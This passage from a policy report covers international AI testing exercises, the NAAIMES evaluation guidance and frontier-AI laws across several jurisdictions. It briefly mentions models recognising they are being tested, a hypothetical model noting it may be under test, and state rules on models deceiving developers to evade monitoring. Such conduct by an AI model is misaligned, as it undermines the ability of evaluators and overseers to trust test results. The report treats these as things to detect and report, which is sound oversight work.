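The estimated gap is therefore 5 points, plus or minus about 10, so the institutes have no good evidence of a real difference. A newspaper that reported "British tests find model less capable than American tests" would be reading too much into ten tasks. Each institute would need about 750 tasks to reduce the margin to 5 points.

The institutes could learn more if both used the same 200 tasks, because they could then compare results task by task. Suppose the model passed ten tasks at the first institute that it failed at the second, and the reverse never happened, leaving a five-point gap. Luck alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in 500 times, so the institutes should look for a difference in their methods. But if 35 tasks went one way and 25 the other, luck could easily explain the same gap. The institutes can only tell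 these cases apart if they exchange results for every task.

The language comparisons in the agents exercise have this problem. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. Even this gap of nearly 10 points could be due to chance if the two sets of tasks are treated as separate samples. Seah and colleagues recognised the problem and gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures. The difference between Model A's average of 46% and Model B's 23% is much harder to attribute to chance.

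Repeating the same tasks averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the tasks may still be a poor sample, so repetition reduces uncertainty only up to a point. In the hacking tests, the uncertainty stopped shrinking noticeably after about five attempts.

A narrow margin of error can also mislead. On the pilot's reading test, the British and American institutes each reported a margin of less than half a point, but their scores differed by more than nine points, which chance could hardly explain. The difference came from their prompts, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the institutes had tested different models.

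### Who ran the models

After the pilot, the Network moved some way towards having one institute run everything, which is one way to avoid such differences. Singapore ran the main language tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and the hacking tests used Britain's Inspect software. The Network reported that agreeing on a common set-up in advance saved time and made the answers easier to compare.

The drawback is that most members then depend on the few that run the tests. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada helped run a model in any of the three exercises. In the third, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran and graded them by its own method. Adan and colleagues argue that this lets Kenya contribute without giving it the means to investigate a risk by itself. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and lead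 at least one part of an exercise. They acknowledge that the records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Because Canada is wealthy, national wealth alone does not easily explain the division of labour.

Adan and colleagues also point out that in the agents exercise the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little control over the grading system. This is a fair concern about those languages, but lack of control cannot fully explain the graders' unreliability, because in the previous exercise the AI grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese, and Japan was one of the leaders.

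Letting more members run tests also has scientific value because they can check each other's results. The institutes found the problem with Singapore's maths score because two others had run the same test independently. If only Singapore had run it, 89.9% would probably have looked reasonable. Australia and Japan provided a similar check in the second exercise by rerunning the Mandarin and Japanese tests. A sensible compromise would be to agree on a common set-up and have at least two institutes run each important test.

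### Cooperation on public models

The three exercises give good evidence that government testers from different countries can work together on technical problems without a treaty or a change in any country's law. The testers exchanged code, logs and translations, and France shared an internal benchmark. They also published their mistakes. In July 2026 the Network followed with guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

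The exercises are much weaker evidence about the safety of particular models. Vij and colleagues did not attribute their results to named models, and Seah and colleagues did not name theirs at all, so a government could not use either report to decide which models to buy or restrict. The Network said nobody should read the second exercise as a judgement on whether a model was fit for release.

The joint tests are also weak evidence of whether governments would share sensitive results. Every model the Network named was open-weight, so members needed no special permission from a developer and had little to hide from one another. The unnamed Model A was closed-weight, but Seah and colleagues do not describe it as unreleased. Most of the subjects were not very secret either. The exercises covered fraud, privacy and public hacking challenges, and none tested whether a model could help someone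 make a biological weapon.

This cooperation would be harder with an unreleased model. The institutes had to read each other's code and transcripts to explain a six-point gap on school maths. If two institutes disagreed about whether a new model could help design a pathogen, contracts and secrecy rules like those that limit the UK-US exchanges might stop them from sharing code and transcripts, and they would then have no way to find out which score was wrong.

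## The International Network's agreed evaluation practice

Institutes that cannot read each other's transcripts can still agree in advance on how to run a test and what to report. The International Network has concentrated on this since December 2025 and published its first guidance for testers in July 2026.

### A forum with ten members

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The ten founders (nine countries and the EU) are still the only members. CSIS listed Germany and Italy as potential members, but neither has joined in its own right.

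The founders called the Network a "forum" for technical expertise. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a company hand over a model, and its members do not have to follow its advice. The British institute, which now coordinates the Network, cannot compel companies at home either, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The EU's AI Office is an exception among the members because it helps enforce the AI Act.

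The fact sheet that NIST (2024) published for the San Francisco meeting lists the Network's four broad original priorities: safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be "actionable", among other qualities, and planned to develop a shared approach to these assessments.

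### Why the Network dropped "safety"

In December 2025, the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became coordinator. Their stated aim also changed, from "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" in 2024 to internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do.

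The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the Network had changed its name because its priorities had evolved and the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, found a similar explanation in a draft document, which called the change a "re-focus".

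Another reading is that the members dropped the word "safety" to keep the United States in. There is a fair amount of circumstantial evidence for this. In March 2025, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. NIST's consortium of outside organisations did the same in 2026, and The National (2026) reported that NIST linked the change to President Trump's AI action plan. The Canadian, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes all kept "safety" in their names, so there was no general move away from it among the members. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans who want to work with Washington to frame their proposals around cybersecurity or catastrophic risk instead of "AI safety".

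Evidence also supports the official explanation. The Network's joint exercises had focused mainly on testing methods from the beginning, so the new name describes its work quite well. The Trump administration may not have needed persuading to stay in the Network. In May 2025, it was considering renaming the American institute the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", and an early draft of the announcement kept international engagement among the institute's duties, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

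Both explanations could easily be true. A network for measurement science was probably easier for American officials to defend at home, and the other members could accept the name without changing much of their technical work. Neither government gave American membership as a reason in its public announcements, and nobody outside the talks can know whether the United States would have left a network with the old name.

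The United States was absent from the third joint exercise, but it has not withdrawn from the Network as a whole. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft guidance became the main basis for the Network's own. Some critics nonetheless think the Americans have largely left. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, describes the Network as frayed and its coordinating function as "increasingly nominal", because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing commitments.

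### What the members agreed after San Diego

The members published their conclusions in February 2026 in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight areas of agreement. Before a test, evaluators should decide what it is for, match the set-up to that purpose, and consider whether the model will behave differently in other languages and cultures. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and take steps to make the findings valid outside the test, including estimating their uncertainty. Their reports should contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and give the main findings in language non-specialists can understand.

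Few scientists would object to any of this. The five questions that the members left open are closer to what divides governments:

- Should an evaluation start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they lack time, money or staff?
- Which methods and results should they share, and which should they keep back?
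- How flexible should a template for reports be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, with its tools and data, instead of the model alone?

The question about risk models is especially important for safety frameworks. A score of 70% on a biology test is hard to turn into a capability threshold unless someone has worked out what a person could do with a model that gets that score. But some participants in San Diego noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, since an evaluator may only want to compare models on a public benchmark.

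Three institutes have since published answers to some of these questions, which AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about aims and methods, while withholding details such as hacking datasets and successful jailbreaks. France's advises evaluators with few resources to identify which results would change a decision and start with light tests that show whether a deeper study is worthwhile. Singapore's explains how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. These are the institutes' own views, and other members could disagree.

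### The scope of the July 2026 guidance

The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that governments and businesses rely on to test models. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The advice is mainly for people who measure a model's abilities with existing tests, such as multiple-choice exams or open questions with a list of marking criteria.

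The members chose these tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first. They left out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need specialist expertise, studies of how a model tends to behave, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something.

Those exclusions cover most of the tests that matter for frontier safety frameworks. They include uplift studies, such as trials that compare novices with and without a model's help, which are perhaps the most direct test of a biological-weapons threshold. They also rule out tests that use agents, as many of the British and American hacking tests did. Two of the Network's three joint exercises would fall outside the scope, because one tested safeguards in ten languages and the other tested agents. NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also apply to agents and that it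 may cover the excluded areas later.

### Choosing a test and running it

An evaluator should first write down why it is running the test and exactly what it wants to measure. "Medical knowledge" would be too vague, because a model could know a lot about anatomy and little about medicines. The evaluator then looks for a public benchmark that measures the chosen ability and checks whether it is suitable. If the best models all score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer show which is better. If the questions have been online for years, the models may have learned the answers in training.

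NAAIMES also asks evaluators to consider whether to automate grading at all, since automation can push them towards testing abilities that are easy for a machine to score. Evaluators who do automate it should compare the machine's grades with human grades on a representative sample. The second joint exercise shows why this comparison is needed. Its AI grader missed about half or more of the answers that Japanese graders found unacceptable.

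When comparing models, evaluators should grade every answer by the same criteria, but they may need to adapt the prompt to each model to find out the most it can do. They should not adapt prompts using the questions that determine the final score, because that would make the score misleading. NAAIMES calls doing so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests trying two to five questions by hand, using 70% to 80% of the benchmark to tune the prompt and settings, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. This split could make the score imprecise. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave about 50 for the final score, and a result near 60% would have a margin of error of almost 14 percentage points either way. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that evaluators with a very large set of questions need not use so many for tuning.

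During the test, evaluators should record the model's version and settings, the company that runs it, and whether its safeguards are on. They should start with small runs to catch faults and keep complete logs. They also need to read transcripts, because an average score will not show whether a model looked up the answers online or recognised that it was being tested.

The guidance has no chapter on analysing or reporting results, and it excludes their interpretation from its scope. NAAIMES instead gives advice on reporting throughout the other chapters, for example on uncertainty and on how to combine several attempts. An evaluator who also follows the February consensus can still work out roughly what a good report should contain.

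### An imaginary report on medicines

Suppose an Australian health department wants to know whether a language model could help hospital pharmacists spot dangerous combinations of medicines. It hires a testing firm, which chooses a public benchmark of 600 written questions with marking criteria. The firm uses 450 questions to prepare the test and keeps the other 150 for the final score. The model answers each of the 150 questions three times, and another language model grades the resulting 450 answers and accepts 366 of them, or 81%.

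| Part of the report | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Main finding | About one answer in five was wrong, and probably slightly more |
| Purpose | To help the department decide whether to try the model in two hospitals |
| Ability tested | Spotting dangerous combinations of two medicines from a written question in English; the test does not cover doses, children or longer conversations |
| Choice of test | The questions resemble those that pharmacists ask, but have been online since 2024, so the model may have seen some in training |
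| Set-up | Model version, provider, final prompt and settings; safeguards on, as they would be in a hospital; no web access, because the model could look up the answers |
| Use of questions | 5 for first attempts, 445 for tuning and 150 for the final score |
| Score | An average of 81% over three attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 86% |
| Human comparison | Pharmacists with their usual reference books scored 90% on the same 150 questions |
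| Check on the grader | Two pharmacists regraded 100 answers and accepted 77, while the AI grader had accepted 83 |
| Faults and odd behaviour | The software cut off 12 answers, so the firm fixed the limit and ran them again; in nine answers, the model mentioned that it might be taking a test |

The firm would also keep its code, its logs and a record of the prompts it rejected, so that others could repeat the work.

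The check on the grader matters because the confidence interval allows for luck in the choice of questions, but not for a lenient grader. The pharmacists accepted six fewer answers per hundred than the AI grader did, so a rough correction would lower the score from 81% to 75%, just outside the interval. NAAIMES mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a small number of human grades to correct a much larger number of machine grades. But it does not require the technique, so a firm could put 81% in its headline, mention the pharmacists' grades further down, and still say it had followed the guidance.

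The firm also has some freedom in how it counts the three attempts.

| How the firm counts a success | Questions out of 150 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three answers is right | 138 | 92% |
| Average over all the answers | Not applicable | 81% |
| All three answers are right | 105 | 70% |

All three scores come from the same logs. NAAIMES asks evaluators to choose a method that fits their purpose and to say which one they used. The average is a reasonable choice for a pharmacist who will ask once, though a cautious department might care more about the 70%. A company selling the model would probably prefer to report the 92%. If a Canadian and a Japanese firm chose different methods, a careful reader could find out why their scores differed, which was much harder in the Network's first joint test.

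### No thresholds and no duty to share

The department would still have to decide whether 81% is good enough. The guidance sets no capability thresholds and does not link scores to release decisions. If the benchmark had been about growing dangerous viruses, the firm could have written almost the same report, and the guidance would not specify the score at which the developer should add safeguards, delay the model or warn a government.

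The Network also doesn't require anyone to share results. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to be open about their methods, but the testing firm could give its report to the department alone, and the department could keep it private. An Australian official who thought the findings might interest Canada would have no obligation to send them. Nobody checks whether evaluators have followed the guidance, and NAAIMES doesn't specify which steps an evaluator with little money could skip.

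Agreeing on methods before thresholds makes sense. A common limit of 80% would be of little use if one institute scored a model at 73% and another scored it at 83%, as the British and American institutes did on the pilot's reading test. The ten members also have very different laws and would probably have published nothing by July if they had first had to agree on when a company must hold back a model.

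However, the omissions also show that the Network's mandate changed along with its name. In 2024, the members listed interpreting tests as an area for common approaches, but two years later they excluded it from their guidance. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing models by their behaviour, describes a similar shift across the institutes and summits away from checking for catastrophic risks before release, though it notes that each change had its own cause. Governments that want the Network to help judge whether models are safe, including those that gave it a role in the Paris Declaration of autumn 2026, will need to agree on much more than the July document contains.

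The EU, a member of the network, can already attach legal consequences to similar ideas. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which NAAIMES cites in a footnote, requires evaluations to be reproducible, with evidence that their results are valid inside and outside the test.

### The American and British accounts

The American government presents the Network largely as a way to advance its own interests. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network, calls the February consensus "preliminary", and says it reflects much of CAISI's own work. NIST also promises that CAISI will keep advocating US interests and "gold-standard measurement science".

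The British account is about trust and adoption. When the Network changed its name, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that trust in AI "isn't a choice - it's a necessity". He also promised to "lead from the front", claiming a leading role for Britain. The UK government argued that people have to trust AI before they will adopt it, and that adoption will create jobs and help businesses grow.

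Neither announcement mentions biological weapons or loss of control. The American interest in business predates the Trump administration. When the Biden administration launched the Network in 2024, NIST said the Network could help avoid a "patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", though NIST gave safety much more prominence then than it does now.

The July guidance reflects both governments' accounts. It opens with the need to "build trust and support confident adoption", which is close to the British wording, while much of the technical advice builds on NIST's draft. NAAIMES also repeatedly refers readers to Singapore's starter kit for testing and recommends Singapore's Moonshot software alongside Britain's Inspect. Adan and colleagues distinguish between setting the rules of an evaluation and contributing tasks or languages to it. Judging by these references, the United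 States, Britain and Singapore have had the most influence on the rules.

The difference in motives hardly matters when members discuss standard errors, but it could matter a great deal if a joint test found something alarming in a leading American model. A US government that takes part to advance American interests might want to keep that result quiet. Britain would have a stronger reason to publish it, because people are unlikely to trust test results if bad news is withheld. But Britain also wants businesses to adopt AI and depends on American companies for access to their models, so it might hesitate too.

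The Network has not yet faced such a case in its tests of public models. AISI says the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. That would bring the Network's work closer to the hacking tests Britain and the United States have so far run under their own agreement.

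## Different rules for the same model in Europe, America and Asia

The International Network's members could agree on how to test a model partly because they did not decide what a developer must do with the results. Lawmakers have decided this for their own territories, in very different ways. A company that offers one model worldwide must deal with a detailed EU law, state laws in California and New York, a lighter national law in South Korea, a Japanese law without penalties, and a British government that relies on voluntary cooperation. The US federal government has no general AI statute.

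### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The strictest duties for such models apply to developers of those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

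The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Under the safety chapter, a developer must write a framework, apply it to each model with systemic risk and send the AI Office a report on each one. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

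The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main delay moved the deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. The duties on frontier models stayed in place. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office gained sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one office can supervise both a chatbot and the model behind it.

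California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law thus turns the kind of promise companies made at Seoul into a legal duty.

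Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it, and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

South Korea's AI framework act has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, have a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report these measures to the science ministry. Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 mainly organises government support for AI. It asks businesses to cooperate with official measures and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice. Britain has no equivalent statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models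 only when developers agree.

| | Scope | Published framework | Outside testing | Incident deadline | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and Code) | Models presumed to have systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, plus others the Commission designates | Code: full version to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed to manage risk | Code: independent evaluators, with exceptions | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
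| California (SB 53) | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; fullest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Required | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used it | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Required | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
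| South Korea | Systems at about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that also meet tests of capability and impact | Not required; results go to the ministry | Not required | No fixed deadline | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, for disobeying a corrective order |
| Japan | AI businesses in general | Not required | Not required | None | None; a headquarters led by the prime minister coordinates policy | None |
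| United Kingdom | No AI statute | Voluntary | Voluntary, through UK AISI | None specific to AI | None for frontier AI | None |

The penalties differ even more than the duties. Europe could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. California could fine the same company $1 million for a violation, and South Korea about $20,000. The Korean government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

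### Where a 405-billion-parameter model falls

A developer can estimate its training computation before it starts, using a common rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition). It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, therefore needs about:

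6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that three institutes tested in the Network's pilot, took almost four times as much computation as the EU's threshold but well under half of California's. If a company released this model for the first time today, EU law would presume that it carried systemic risk, with the duties that follow. Neither California's SB 53 nor the strictest part of the Korean law would apply to it.

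With the same number of parameters, a model would cross the European threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 41 trillion. SB 53 also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If the developer used another 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on these, the total would pass 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model would become a "frontier model" in California even though its number of parameters had not changed.

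GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security-policy centre, sees a "rough consensus" forming around computation thresholds. It points to South Korea, China and a draft US bill, and proposes a shared band from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But the EU, which has the most demanding law, set its threshold ten times below the bottom of that band. The leading American developers' newest models probably exceed both thresholds, so the gap matters more for companies slightly behind them, including some European ones, and for smaller open-weight models.

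A well-trained small model can outperform an older large one, and governments account for this in different ways. The European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. South Korea combines computation with other tests. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. Even if every government adopted a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, these adjustments could soon lead them to classify the same model differently again.

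### One theft, several deadlines

Suppose an American developer with more than $500 million in revenue has signed the European code and trained its newest model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At 9 a.m. on 1 February 2027, it discovers that someone has copied the model's weights, but nobody has been hurt yet. At 9 a.m. on 10 February, it learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result.

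| | After the theft | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | First report by 6 February | First report on the death by 20 February |
| California | No report due | Report by 25 February |
| New York | No report due | Report by 9 a.m. on 13 February |
| South Korea | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |
| Japan and the UK | No duty under an AI law | No duty under an AI law |

California and New York would not require a report on 1 February because they count a theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The European code treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the company five days to report it. In this example, the company must tell the EU's AI Office by 6 February but has no duty to tell California or New York about the theft for nine days. GCSP cites California's reporting rule as evidence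 of convergence and mentions weight theft, but leaves out the condition that someone must be hurt.

After the death, New York would get its report twelve days before California. In both states, if the attack was still going on and other patients were in imminent danger, the company would also have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The European deadline could be shorter too, because the Code allows only two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the hospital might qualify.

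The result changes again if the attackers had paid for a subscription. The death would still be a serious incident in Europe, but it would probably not be reportable in California or New York. Misuse by a customer is neither a theft of weights nor a loss of control, and the remaining category for actual harm depends on a "catastrophic risk". Both states define that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. But they do require a report, even if nobody is harmed, when a model outside a test deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

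A British or Japanese developer could still have duties under other laws. If the thieves had taken patients' records, for example, UK data protection law would normally give the organisation responsible for the records 72 hours to report the breach. But neither country requires a report just because a frontier model was involved. The American company could warn Britain's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and has good reason to, since it wants the institute's help with security.

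Foreign governments might not see the mandatory reports either. SB 53 lets California's officials pass an incident report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is broader and allows the state's new office to send reports to "other governmental entities". Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. They will publish anonymised summaries instead, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

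This complicates the German Marshall Fund's suggestion that European officials build links with the state agencies that enforce these laws. EU and Californian staff could usefully compare methods, but to see a particular Californian report, the EU might have to ask the US federal government or the company.

### Who signed the European code

Most of the leading Western developers signed the whole Code of Practice. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM and Mistral had not published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but under the Code they need one for any model with systemic risk.

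Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach. It must still comply with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, and show the Commission by other means that it does.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would hold back both the development of advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. Google signed despite similar worries about slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

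Kaplan's second complaint has some substance. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, while the Code specifies when to bring in outside evaluators and how many days developers have to report a death. A code is meant to supply some of this detail, and companies that dislike it can propose another way to meet the same duty. The Act still binds Meta, but by refusing to sign, Meta gave up the easier way of proving compliance and may face more questions from the AI Office. Whether a company signed therefore reflects how it wants to deal with the regulator more than which rules bind it. The signatures also suggest that safety was not the main obstacle, at least for xAI.

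### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's main measure on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

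Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

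This approach has an advantage over a compute threshold because it is based on what a model can do. But the order deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, whereas the European and state laws also cover biological weapons and loss of control. The test is also secret. A French regulator that knows a model's size and training data can calculate whether it exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but cannot determine whether it is "covered" in Washington. The order does not mention allied governments or specify whether they may see the results.

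### Congress and the dispute over state laws

The Trump administration objects to state AI laws more strongly than to the idea of testing. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, for example by arguing that they interfere with trade between states or violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. SB 53 remains in force, and the German Marshall Fund notes that many legal experts expect the order itself to face challenges because only Congress can override state law.

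The administration has therefore asked Congress to act, arguing in March 2026 that states should not regulate AI development because such work is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The administration would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children.

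Congress has been reluctant to override the states without putting anything in their place. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, offers more of an exchange. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, shows how much the draft takes from the states:

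- Large developers would publish frameworks, and the compute threshold would be 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as in California.
- Developers would report critical incidents to the federal AI centre, then called CAISI, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk. An incident would not have to cause actual harm to count, so the theft in the earlier example would probably be reportable at once.
- Auditors with a federal licence would check large developers within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that.
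- Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.
- States could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years.

The last item would probably suspend the main parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also cause arguments over where development ends. For example, a state rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a rule that forced them to retrain the underlying model might not.

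Some supporters of federal regulation also criticized the draft. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it in that form. The institute would prefer a bill that overrides fewer state laws and gives the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

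By September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher version that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models would bring US rules closer to the EU's, under which the Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model, than to Trump's own order. None of this was close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

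Developers disagree about how much power the government should have over model releases. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI should have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but should not be able to stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. A few days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that OpenAI's evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up. This is a serious weakness because CAISI is so small.

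Khan also worries that the country could lose state rules that already work before federal ones are ready. Congress can override state laws in a day, but developing tests for loss of control and training enough auditors will take years. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is ready. SB 53 already has a small version of this idea, since it lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

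### Would one compliance file be enough?

OpenAI argues that the laws in California and New York and a similar bill in Illinois share common requirements and "align with international approaches". If so, a developer could prepare one set of documents and send it to every regulator.

California and New York both require a framework covering the same ten subjects, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights, and much of the wording in their laws is identical. New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California asks how they "approach" it, so a document that satisfies New York should satisfy California too. Both states also accept a system card, the report that many developers already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information.

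The differences between California's and New York's rules are mostly administrative. New York requires large developers to file an ownership statement every two years and to pay a share of the new office's costs. Both states want regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. California lets the company set its own reasonable schedule for these, while in New York the office has to agree to the schedule. The differences may also grow. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a separate bill introduced in May, would add minimum standards for what a framework must contain, which neither state has now.

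Complying with Europe's rules as well takes more work. A developer could reuse its tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are usually the most expensive part. It would need to add an assessment of harmful manipulation, which the American states do not require, and perhaps hire outside evaluators. It would also have to cover models between the two compute thresholds. Khan objects that the existing regimes "do not share definitions, thresholds, or reporting formats". The stolen-weights example supports this, because the same event must be reported in one place but not in another.

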